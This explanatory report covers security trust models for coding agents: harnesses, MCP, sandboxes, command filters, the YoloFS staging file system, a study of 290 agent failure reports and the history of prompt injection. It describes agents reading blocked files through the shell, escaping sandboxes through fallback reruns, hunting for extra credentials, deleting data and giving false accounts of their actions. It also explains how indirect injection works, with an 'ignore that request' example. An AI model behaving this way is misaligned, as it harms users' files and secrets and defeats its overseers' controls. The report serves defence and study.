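# Security trust models for AI agents with access to tools and files

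## How tool-using agents work and what a trust model assumes

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result until the task ends. The actions are operations on a real computer, such as editing a file, running a command or querying an outside service. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as the dominant kind of agent on users' own machines, and names Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor among the products that have reached millions of users.

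A tool-using agent normally acts with the rights of the person who started it, but text that strangers wrote (a web page, a bug report, a comment in a downloaded file) can influence what it does next. A trust model specifies which parties and components a system relies on, for what, and what each may do. The trust models of ordinary operating systems and online services come from an older arrangement, in which people held the rights and programs carried out fixed instructions for them. It is an open question how much of these models still holds for agents.

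### One request through the agent loop

Suppose a programmer opens a terminal in a project directory, starts a coding agent and types "fix the failing test". The agent consists of two pieces of software, a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is an ordinary program that assembles the model's input, carries out the tool calls in its output and applies permission rules. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses in this sense.

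The harness begins by assembling the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex does this. Codex puts the programmer's four-word message last, after the system instructions, the definitions of the available tools, a description of which files and networks commands may reach and when to ask for permission, any instructions from configuration files, and the current directory. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

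The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to carry out an operation. Here the first call will probably use the shell tool to run the test suite. The harness checks the call against its rules and, depending on its settings, runs the command, refuses it, or prompts the user for permission. After the command finishes, the harness appends the output to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. With the error message now in its input, the model makes further calls to search for the relevant source file, read it, edit it and run the tests again, much as in the worked example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A single turn can contain hundreds of calls, and it ends when the model produces a message without a tool call.

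The model acts only by sending requests to the harness, which can inspect each one. This makes the harness the natural place for a check, but it can inspect some requests more thoroughly than others. The harness implements tools such as "read file", so it can compare the path with a rule. It receives a shell command only as text, and once the command starts, the operating system runs it like any other program.

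The context also accumulates. Bolin explains that in Codex each new prompt contains the previous one as an exact prefix, so a file the model read at step 2 is still in its input at step 40. The programmer's request, the project's standing instructions and an error message from some library are all in one sequence of text. Roles mark differences of priority within that sequence, but they are only labels for the model to take into account, unlike an operating system's access check, which a program enforces.

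When the context approaches its size limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. A user who typed "leave the database alone" an hour ago may be relying on an instruction the model no longer receives. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found lost instructions of this kind in 28 of them.

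### Tools from outside the harness

A harness ships with a limited set of tools. To reach others, agent applications use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting to tools and data offered by separate programs. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 revision of the specification, distinguishes a host, clients and servers. The host is the agent application. It creates one client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. A server offers tools, which are functions the model can call, along with data to read and reusable prompt templates. The host does most of the security work. It controls the connections, enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorisation decisions.

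If the failing test reproduces a fault that customers have encountered, the agent might fetch the error report from Sentry, an error-tracking service. Sentry's MCP server runs on Sentry's platform and serves many clients over the web. The agent might also read files through a filesystem server, a process on the programmer's machine that typically serves one client. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses these two to illustrate remote and local servers. The difference affects what the user relies on, because a local server is code that runs on the user's machine, normally with the user's rights, while a remote server is run by someone else, who can change it at any time. A remote server can reach only what the agent sends it and any accounts the user has given it access to.

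Servers contribute text as well as functions. On request, a server returns a list of its tools with a name, description and input format for each, and the host combines the lists from all connected servers into one registry for the model. The protocol's designers wanted no server to read the whole conversation or see into another server. That separation holds between servers but not inside the context, where descriptions and results from all of them can appear together, and the protocol leaves the application to manage the context. The resulting protection can be uneven. In Codex, for example, the sandbox, which limits the files, network and processes a command can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Bolin writes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

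These connections are now common. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, a fourfold increase within the year, and over 950 servers in Claude's directory, which millions of people use every day. Automated builds download such kits repeatedly, so the download figure is a poor measure of the number of people or installations.

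### Principals, authority and what protection rests on

The basic vocabulary for deciding who may do what on a computer is about fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) discusses machines shared by many people. Its central concept is the principal, the entity to which a system grants authorisations and which is accountable for how they are used. A principal usually corresponds to a person, though one person may use several. A principal's authority is the set of rights it holds, and the objects those rights cover form its domain. When a user logs in, the system labels every process of the session with the principal's identifier. When a process tries to open a file, a guard checks the label against the file's list of authorised principals.

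A program normally runs with all the rights of the user who started it, because the guard checks only which user the process is running for, not which program it is or what the user wanted from it. This is convenient because a text editor has to open whichever file its user names next, and nobody can list those files beforehand. A coding agent benefits in the same way. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command that the user could. An agent's inherited authority is the set of rights it holds only because it runs under the user's account or credentials.

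Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a borrowed program can use everything in the borrower's domain, so the borrower must place some trust in whoever supplied it. They discussed several remedies. A user can work under a second principal that has no access to the valuable files, or run the borrowed program in a separate domain. An organisation can confine the program, letting it read data but not pass the data on. They also described systems built on capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name one object and grant a right to it. In these systems, the guard checks the token, not the identity of its holder. Auditing every borrowed program would be too expensive for most organisations, and they thought complete confinement very difficult and perhaps impossible on a shared machine, because a program can signal to outsiders through something as indirect as its pattern of memory use.

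They also collected eight principles for designing protection mechanisms:

| Principle | Demand |
|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the mechanism small and simple enough to inspect |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object |
| Open design | Depend on secret keys, never on a secret design |
| Separation of privilege | Where feasible, require two separate keys |
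| Least privilege | Give each program and user only the rights the job needs |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on |
| Psychological acceptability | Make correct use easy enough to become routine |

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A violation signals possible trouble and calls for a closer look. Least privilege is the most visibly difficult one to apply to agents. Fixing a test requires reading the project, changing a few files and running the test suite. It does not usually require the programmer's login keys for other machines. But an agent decides on each step after seeing the result of the last, so neither the user nor the harness can determine at the start exactly which rights the job will need. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) add in *SoK*, a survey of security in agent interactions, that instructions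 are often ambiguous, which leaves the rights a job needs without a clear definition.

Every protection scheme depends on some components working correctly. In the simplest machine that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, this component is the supervisor, the only program that can set the boundaries of all the others. If it makes a mistake, a process can end up with the wrong rights. Security engineers call the full set of these components the trusted computing base. "Trusted" means only that the protection fails if the component fails. Engineers try to keep the base small because its faults go unnoticed in normal use, when nobody is attempting improper access, and only close inspection finds them.

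For an agent, the operating system and the harness belong to this base. Whether the model does depends on the design. If the model's behavior is the only safeguard against sending a private file to a stranger, the model is part of the base, even though nobody can inspect it line by line as they could a small supervisor. A sandbox or a fixed rule in the harness can take the model out of the base for the harm that the sandbox or rule blocks.

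### Six assumptions made for human users

Shi and colleagues write that traditional security often treated authorisation as a stand-in for trust, assuming that anyone who passed the checks would behave predictably. This report divides that expectation into six parts, listed below, any of which can fail without the others. The division is the report's own, though most of the parts have a basis in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper.

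1. *Discretion.* Broad rights are tolerable because a person uses them with judgement. An employee who could delete a whole project seldom does, and knows when to ask first. Saltzer and Schroeder use "discretionary" more narrowly, for access rules that the creator of an object may change. Their main reason for limiting such control was less the disobedient employee than the complex program from an outside supplier.

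2. *Fixed program.* Code, and not the data it reads, decides what a program does. A compiler that meets an English sentence in a comment skips over it. An audit of a borrowed program makes sense only on this assumption, since the auditor reads the code and infers from it how the program will treat data that does not yet exist. In an agent the harness is fixed code, but the next action depends on everything in the context.

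3. *Identity shows intent.* A request under a user's credentials is that user's wish. Complete mediation, in the 1975 account, requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and the label on the process supplies one. What the label identifies is the accountable principal. It carries no information about whose words led to the request.

4. *Stable object.* What someone approved is what later runs. Saltzer and Schroeder praised the shared master copy of a library program because an improvement then reaches every user at once. The same property means that yesterday's approval covers today's version, which the approver may never have seen. They did advise suspicion of systems that remember the result of an earlier authority check, though their concern was that the rights might have changed, and here it is the program.

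5. *Informed consent.* Whoever approves an action knows what the approval allows. The principle of psychological acceptability comes close to this: people make fewer mistakes when their picture of the protection matches the mechanism they operate. Zhong and colleagues give a case where the match fails. A user approves an ordinary-looking build command, and a malicious component of the project reads a login key while the build runs. Nothing in the command's text gives a sign of it.

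6. *Separable rights.* Permissions that are safe singly are safe together. Access lists encourage this view because they grant rights object by object. Saltzer and Schroeder already had a counterexample. A program may read a document about both pricing policy and a new product, and may write to a file about pricing policy alone. By copying from the first to the second it reveals the product to people who had no right to know of it. Their answer was to restrict what the program may write according to what it may read.

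None of the six assumptions was ever strictly true of people. Employees misjudge, approve things they have not read and act on forged letters. The assumptions worked as approximations, partly because a person at a keyboard can only act so fast and can be held to account afterwards. An agent may violate several of them within one session.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

A trust model also has to specify what could go wrong inside the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent pursues the user's goal in ways the user wouldn't approve, for instance by searching configuration files for other access tokens after its own login fails. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. In prompt injection, text from someone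 with no authority over the agent leads it to do what that person wants. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own.

When Anthropic introduced this feature, it wrote that it evaluated every model for this kind of misalignment but did not see it in practice. It attributed the examples it gave from its internal incident log to overeagerness. These included deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and attempting to change a production database.

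Public reports show a similar pattern. Of the 290 that Zhong and colleagues collected from February 2024 to March 2026, 130 involved a model action that did not match the user's intent, 56 involved a failure to follow an instruction, and 21 involved prompt injection. Some reports were counted under more than one cause. These are counts of complaints and published weaknesses, so they cannot show how often each problem occurs. They probably understate injection, because a programmer notices a missing directory but not a stolen credential. In the reports where the affected user never became aware of the harm, a security researcher typically described the theft.

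Anthropic argues that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. This holds for a sandbox without network access, which stops an upload whatever the cause, but the value of other defences depends on the cause. A scanner that looks for planted instructions in web pages does nothing about an agent that deletes the wrong branch unprompted. Clearer wording from the user can prevent an honest mistake but would do little against a model with its own aims. A failure rate measured on mistakes is also weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker who writes injected text can study the harness's checks and try again, while mistakes do not adapt to them.

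## Inherited authority over files and the shell

Most of what a coding agent can do on a computer comes from inherited authority, which the security literature calls ambient authority. OpenAI, for example, writes that Codex can by default do everything its user can. Granted authority, by contrast, covers rights someone gave the agent on purpose, such as write access to one directory or a token for one repository.

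Whether an agent inherits a secret or the programmer has to supply it can depend on where the agent runs. On a laptop, Codex inherits every key and password file in the programmer's home directory, including those the programmer has forgotten. OpenAI's hosted version runs in a separate container, and the programmer has to enter any secrets in the configuration. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, these secrets are available only during a setup phase, which installs the project's dependencies, and the service removes them before the agent starts work. The programmer may still enter more secrets than the job needs, but there is a complete list of them, which nobody has for the secrets on the laptop.

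### A key the agent never needs

An SSH key is a small file that lets its holder log in to other machines without a password. It is usually stored in a standard folder in the user's home directory, where any program running under the user's account can read it. An agent fixing a failing test doesn't need the key. Under the discretion assumption, unneeded access does no harm because its holder doesn't use it. The programmer, for example, could have copied the key anywhere at any time but only used it to log in.

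This assumption is less reliable for agents. Two reports that Zhong and colleagues collected involved no attacker. In one, a user asked for a file in the project and the agent searched the whole home directory. In the other, the agent printed three credential files into the conversation, exposing at least eight tokens and passwords.

When an agent reads a file, the contents enter its context, which the harness normally sends to the company that runs the language model. A person can open the same file without sending it anywhere. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) starts from this problem. It concerns a fluid-flow program that includes a research group's unpublished or licensed models, whose source code leaves the machine when an agent reads it.

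The user can tell the agent to stay away from the key, but this still relies on the discretion assumption, because the instruction is only text in the agent's context. In 38 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent ignored an instruction. So the assumption fails for secrets, though it may hold well enough for ordinary project files. An agent can use good judgement in thousands of sessions and still leak a key in the next, and the owner can replace the key but cannot undo the leak.

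The main products nevertheless leave such files readable by default. Even with Claude Code's sandbox on, shell commands can read almost the entire computer. Anthropic warns in its documentation that this includes credential files, and the product has no built-in list of credentials to block, so it blocks only the ones the user names. OpenAI's Codex can read files almost anywhere by default. Cursor's agent can read files outside the workspace without approval unless the user chooses a stricter setting.

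These defaults are practical because programs read configuration files in the home directory, package managers use shared folders, and many people work across several projects at once. Blocking only the SSH folder would break less, but it could still stop the agent from publishing its changes over a connection that uses the SSH key, which the programmer may want it to do. Whether the agent needs the key depends on the task, but a fixed rule about a path is the same for every task.

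### Policies, filters and sandboxes

Harnesses limit inherited authority with three kinds of guardrail. A policy on built-in tools checks the path whenever the harness itself reads or edits a file. A command filter matches the text of each shell command against patterns, then allows the command, refuses it or asks the user to decide. A sandbox applies while the command runs, when the operating system stops the command and every process it starts from accessing anything outside the sandbox's boundary.

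Zhong and colleagues compared how six harnesses set these guardrails around the end of March 2026:

| Harness | Built-in tools inside the project | Built-in tools outside it | Default command filter | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 rules | Optional |
| Codex | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse writing | 120 rules | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 rules | None |
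| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | 75 rules | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | 122 rules | Optional |

"With fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside the sandbox. A person who moves from Copilot to Cursor and keeps the same habits has quite different protection. A single column can also be misleading. For example, Codex's built-in tools prompt the user before reading outside the project, but according to OpenAI the default mode can read almost anywhere, presumably because shell commands don't go through those tools.

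This gap between the built-in tools and the shell is the most common guardrail failure in the reports, with 77 cases. Typically, the harness blocks a read through its own file tool, and the agent then reads the same file with an ordinary shell command. The agent can do this without intending to evade the guardrail, because after the first attempt fails, the shell is another way to get the file for its task.

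In Claude Code, a rule that denies the built-in tool access to a path is also added to the sandbox's configuration. But if a user blocks the path only in the sandbox settings, the built-in tool can still read it. A user who sets one of the two and tests only that one may wrongly conclude that the file is out of reach.

### Why the text of a command does not settle its effect

A command filter allows or blocks a command before it runs, based only on its text, but many different commands can have the same effect. A user who wants to prevent deletion can block `rm`, the usual delete command, but a line of Python can also delete files, and some search utilities can delete the files they find. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains that interpreters such as Python easily defeat these filters because the filters match shell syntax, which does not describe what a Python program does.

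The same command text can also have many different effects. The command `python3 setup.py` runs whatever the script contains at that moment, and an approval covers all of it. In one of Zhong and colleagues' cases, attackers found arguments that made commands on the approved list write files and run the attackers' code. A variable set in front of a command can also change which program runs, so Claude Code applies its regular permission checks to such commands even when they run in the sandbox.

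The usual response is a longer list. Copilot's 122 default rules take up 5,600 lines of code. Roy recorded the history of one deny list over five weeks. Its purpose throughout was to keep an agent away from two paths, but it grew from 14 rules to 586 and from 10 command names to 145. The number of new command names fell with each of the four revisions, from 118 to 13, 4 and 0, but the list still had gaps. The last revision added 30 rules. Fifteen of the commands already on the list had guarded the protected directory but not the protected file, and nothing in the system had checked that the rules for the two matched.

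Long deny lists also block a good deal of harmless work. Roy counted 64 refusals over seven weeks of ordinary research. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands into one line, and the harness refused the whole line even though only one command contained a guarded word.

Lists of approved commands can allow too much. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace a word in a file, it generated a long one-line script and offered the user a rule that would approve every later use of the same editing command, on any file. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model decides on approvals, discards the user's broadest standing approvals when the user turns it on, including blanket access to the shell and to script interpreters. Anthropic adds that any list of these overly broad rules will be incomplete.

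One alternative to judging commands by their text is to restrict which files a program can refer to. *Language-Based Agent Control* does this by preventing the agent's programs from referring to a file by an arbitrary string. A program instead starts with a capability, a token that grants access to one directory, and can narrow it to a file inside. The programming language's type system enforces the limit. The design works for programs written in that language, but a coding agent mostly runs existing tools that expect ordinary paths.

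### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox restricts access directly, so it doesn't need to interpret commands. A rule against writing outside the project applies equally to `rm`, a Python script or a program that a build tool started three steps down. Anthropic says the boundary holds whatever command the model runs, even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

Roy's paper gives a rough measure of the gain. It lists fifteen routes by which the contents of a protected file could reach the agent's context and checks each against the permission rules and the sandbox in one installation of a coding agent. Both mechanisms covered two routes, the sandbox alone covered seven, the permission rules alone covered one, and neither covered the other five. Roy tried only two of the routes and worked out the rest from the vendor's documentation and the behavior of the shell. The counts therefore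 describe what each mechanism can express in that installation, not how often an attack would succeed.

A sandbox also reduces the number of prompts the user has to answer. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Cursor engineers Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, observes that people who approve terminal commands automatically get much more out of their agents but take on more risk. With a sandbox in place, the harness can approve commands by default. Cursor's *Terminal* describes this as the normal mode, in which commands run without a prompt but are confined to the workspace. Codex is similar, with network access off and writes limited to the project and temporary folders. In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on. OpenAI requires its own staff to use the sandbox and restricts which network destinations Codex can reach for them.

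Confining writes to the project directory is not enough on its own, because some project files later take effect outside the sandbox. The harness reads its settings from the project, and the version-control system runs scripts stored there. A confined command that could edit these files could gain wider rights in the next session. Claude Code therefore blocks writes to its settings, to shell startup files and to those scripts, even inside the writable directory, and Codex makes the corresponding folders read-only.

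The most frequent complaint about sandboxes is that they block legitimate work. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Anthropic's documentation lists Docker, the container system, as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers cannot connect from inside the sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because each new tool may need its own exception.

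Exceptions to a sandbox weaken its protection. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside. In the ordinary mode the user sees a prompt, but if the user has already written a rule approving the command, the rule also covers the retry, and the command runs with the user's full rights and no prompt. Someone who wrote the rule to avoid interruptions may not realise that it also lets the command run outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers to rerun failed commands without protection lead some users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

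A sandbox does not protect what is inside it, so the agent can still delete the project's uncommitted files or read a password stored in the project. Anthropic notes that any setup with network access can leak whatever the agent can read, so a sandbox needs limits on both files and the network to protect an SSH key that it leaves readable. Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, covers only shell commands, so the built-in file tools, local MCP servers and the user's automatic scripts run outside it. Running the whole process in a container or virtual machine closes that gap but requires more setup.

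Inside the boundary, a path rule also cannot distinguish one program from another. In Roy's case, the compiler must read the protected models to build the software, but the agent must not read them. Because the agent starts the compiler and both run under one account, the sandbox cannot distinguish their reads. The five uncovered routes all use programs that the agent may already start. Some operating systems can assign rights to programs as well as to users. SELinux, a Linux security mechanism, can run the compiler in a separate domain with its own rights, but this requires control over the kernel, which an ordinary user lacks. Alternatively, a second account can hold the protected files and build the software on request. That account must filter its output because compiler error messages quote the source, and a filter strict enough to hide the source may remove the messages the agent needs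 to correct its work.

Finally, a sandbox protects only if it is running and correctly configured. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, and an administrator has to change a setting to make it refuse to start. Codex's sandbox may fail inside some containers. OpenAI then advises turning it off and relying on the container, but warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. Specialists also make configuration mistakes. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached outside organisations' systems from misconfigured security tests.

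### What 290 public reports show

Zhong and colleagues studied how these guardrails fail in use, drawing on 290 reports. Users filed 205 of these as GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack path, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

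Among the 207 recorded incidents and exploits, leaving out reports where the relevant detail was unknown, unwanted writing made up 44% of the cases, deletion 39% and leaked secrets 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project to system files, the user's other files or secrets. Inherited authority matters most directly in these cases, because an agent with rights to the project alone could not have caused them. In the majority, the harm stayed within the project, where the agent had good reason to be working.

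About 40% of the losses were unrecoverable, including 23% in which the data was gone completely. In one case, an agent lost 110 legal documents by copying the empty placeholder files that a cloud storage service keeps on the local disk, then deleting the originals. Another 29% of the losses took considerable effort to repair. In 68% of the reports that mention the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of events.

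The study then assigned causes to all 290 reports, often more than one to a report:

| Source of the failure | Reports | Causes within it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instruction not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrail failure (147), policy too rigid for the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval of everything (80), prompt that did not reveal the effect (31) |

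The totals overlap and add up to 491, so a typical report combines a mistake by the model with a guardrail that did not stop it or a user who had stopped checking. In one case, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

A collection of reports like this can show that a kind of failure occurs and how it unfolds. For example, it includes cases where command filters failed in practice. It cannot be used to estimate the rate of failure or rank products. Claude Code's 97 reports may reflect its number of users and its busy public issue tracker as much as its safety. People are also more likely to post about severe losses than small ones, which probably raises the share of unrecoverable cases.

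The harness total requires particularly careful interpretation. Some of the reports in the study's list ask for better warning labels, or complain that the harness asked for permission too often or that a sandbox would not start. These are fair criticisms of a guardrail, but none involves an agent misusing a file. A high count of harness faults is also to be expected because 205 of the study's reports are issues filed with developers, mostly harness developers.

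The count for prompt injection is low partly because victims seldom notice a theft. It is also low because when a security researcher publishes a working exploit, it counts as one report however many users the attack could reach, the same as a deleted folder that affects one person. The figure of 21 is good evidence that agents do much damage with no attacker involved, but it is little evidence of how large the risk from attackers is.

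### A file system that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues conclude from these reports that users and agents lack reliable information about what a command does to files and control over it. Their remedy, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the real files. It puts both the information and the control in the file system, the part of the operating system that every file access passes through.

When a command writes to a file, YoloFS stages the change by storing the new contents separately and leaving the original alone. It maps each path to the new contents, the original file or, if the file was deleted, nothing. The agent sees the files with its changes applied, so its commands behave normally. At the end, the user sees a list of everything added, changed, removed or renamed, and either commits the changes or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

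YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the result looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier state, which YoloFS rebuilds by replaying a journal of changes up to that point. The abandoned steps stay in the journal, so the user can still examine them.

Staging cannot protect secrets because a read cannot be undone, so YoloFS controls access by path. A rule can allow a path, forbid it, make it read-only or require the user's approval first. It applies to everything below that path unless a more specific rule overrides it. If a malicious component tries to read the user's SSH key during a build, YoloFS pauses the read and asks the user about that file, which is far easier to judge than a build command. If the user doesn't answer, YoloFS denies the read.

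To test the design, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. They varied how well the effect was concealed, from a short readable script to a compiled program without source code. Claude Code without YoloFS and Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. Codex always asked for permission to run the command outside its sandbox, but it showed the user only the command, with no sign of the danger.

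With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 tasks without being told to look for it. In the other 3, it judged the changes normal. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for ordinary deployment. The real files still survived because the changes were waiting for the user's decision.

The researchers count all 11 as prevented harm, but those 3 depend on a user reading the final list and objecting, which the experiment did not test with people. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out. It would be easier to miss in a session that changes several hundred files, and a malicious edit to a file the task was supposed to change would look less suspicious than a missing folder.

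A second test measured the burden on the user with 112 simple file operations, some inside the project, some outside it and some through links that led elsewhere. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of times the user had to act fell from 0.9 per task to 0.4. Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task. It tried each command in its sandbox first and asked the user only after a failure, which took 1.8 tool calls per task instead of 1.1. On simple operations, then, an ordinary sandbox with fallback is as convenient as YoloFS. YoloFS's advantage is in what it asks about and in the ability to undo.

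The comparison probably favors YoloFS a little. The researchers told all agents to use shell commands to make the harnesses comparable, but Claude Code asks permission for most shell commands and has less strict rules for its own file tools. The test program also chose "allow" every time, so it counted the permission questions but did not test whether people would answer them well.

YoloFS controls only files, so it cannot recall a message or restore a remote database. By default, it does not prompt for access within the project, so an agent can still read a password stored there. It also leaves the user to decide whether the task justifies opening a sensitive file. *AgentBouncer* (2026) gives that decision to a second model, which receives each requested file access together with the agent's task and current tool call. The model is instructed to deny access to private keys and credential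 files unless the task explicitly requires them, and to allow harmless accesses even when it is unclear whether they are necessary. Such a rule would deny the SSH key to an agent that is fixing a test but allow it for an agent whose task is to replace the key, a distinction no path rule can make. However, the second model becomes part of the trusted computing base, and any access it wrongly allows goes through.

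## What prompt injection is

Prompt injection involves an attacker, whereas most of the damage in the 290 reports of agents misusing files did not. It undermines two of the six assumptions: that code alone decides what a program does, and that a request made under a user's credentials reflects what that user wants.

### From a translation trick to a class of attack

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), responding to examples that Riley Goodside had published the day before. Developers were building products on OpenAI's GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and a user's text into one string. Goodside asked the model to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and produce a different phrase. The model followed it, even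 when the original instructions warned that the text might contain such a trick. Goodside then tried marking the text as data by putting it in quotation marks, but another programmer soon found a way around that. Within days, strangers had made a recruitment company's Twitter bot threaten to overthrow the president.

These attackers typed their text straight into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered attacks in which the user is harmless and the attacker is someone else. When an application retrieves web pages, emails or code, an attacker can plant text where the model will find it, without access to the application itself. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's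 browser, including text that the page's author had made invisible to people. Greshake and colleagues compared processing such text to running arbitrary code. For a chatbot, the comparison was partly a prediction, but a coding agent has a shell and acts with its user's authority, so planted text can lead it to run real commands.

### A definition and its neighbours

Prompt injection occurs when untrusted content causes a model to act on the wishes of the content's author instead of the principal's. It is indirect when the content is in material the agent reads during a task. The author may have authority over the text but has none over the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that a web page's author may decide what the page contains and a tool provider may return data, but neither role includes a right to redefine the user's task.

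Early writing often also used "prompt injection" for jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model break its maker's rules, for example by inventing a fictional scenario where the rules don't apply. Jailbreaking is a conflict between the user and the company that supplies the model. In indirect injection, the user is the victim and usually doesn't know the injected text exists.

Ordinary deception doesn't require giving the agent an instruction. If forged reviews persuade a shopping agent to buy a bad kettle, the agent has still weighed the reviews as its user asked, and a person might have bought the same kettle. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can also do harm through the arguments of a tool call, even when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, an agent might copy a false account number from an invoice into a payment request.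 Malicious code does its damage when a computer executes it, whether or not a model reads it. An attacker can combine these methods, such as by planting text that leads an agent to install a malicious package.

The wording of a sentence is not enough to show whether it is an injection. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document containing a request to send the completed report to a certain address. The request is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only text to summarise if the user asked for a summary. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reaches a similar view through contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and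 the terms on which it is shared. A filter given only the text lacks most of this information.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query them. A careless website builds a query by joining its own command to whatever a visitor typed as a user name, so a visitor who types the rest of a command can make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name. In 2022 Willison hoped for a model that would take instructions and input separately in the same way. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

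The fullest argument that the parallel misleads comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its technical director for platforms research, whom the agency identifies only by first name and initial, published it on 8 December 2025. The argument of David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: SQL injection is curable because a database engine processes commands and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce the difference.

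A language model does not distinguish instructions from data. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it.

Detectors, special training and markings around data are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to language models, which don't have one built in. None of them is therefore equivalent to a parameterised query, where the database itself keeps commands and data separate.

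Conclusion: Developers can make prompt injection rarer and less harmful, but they cannot remove it.

In some places David C writes that there is "a good chance" prompt injection has no proper cure, but elsewhere he states flatly that the risk will remain. He advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can always lead into misusing its authority, and limiting its actions with ordinary software.

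The premise about databases is sound, although the fix took a long time to spread. By his account SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after it was first described, and The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures and LinkedIn among the victims of that period. The premise is weaker when he extends it to buffer overflows, attacks in which data overruns its space in memory and the processor executes it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) observe in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that ordinary computers keep code and data in the same memory and cannot tell them apart without outside enforcement. Manufacturers added that enforcement later. From 2003, AMD's processors could mark regions of memory as non-executable, and attackers responded by reusing code that was already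 executable. There is therefore a precedent for adding a boundary to an architecture built without one, though containing the problem took about three decades and several overlapping defences.

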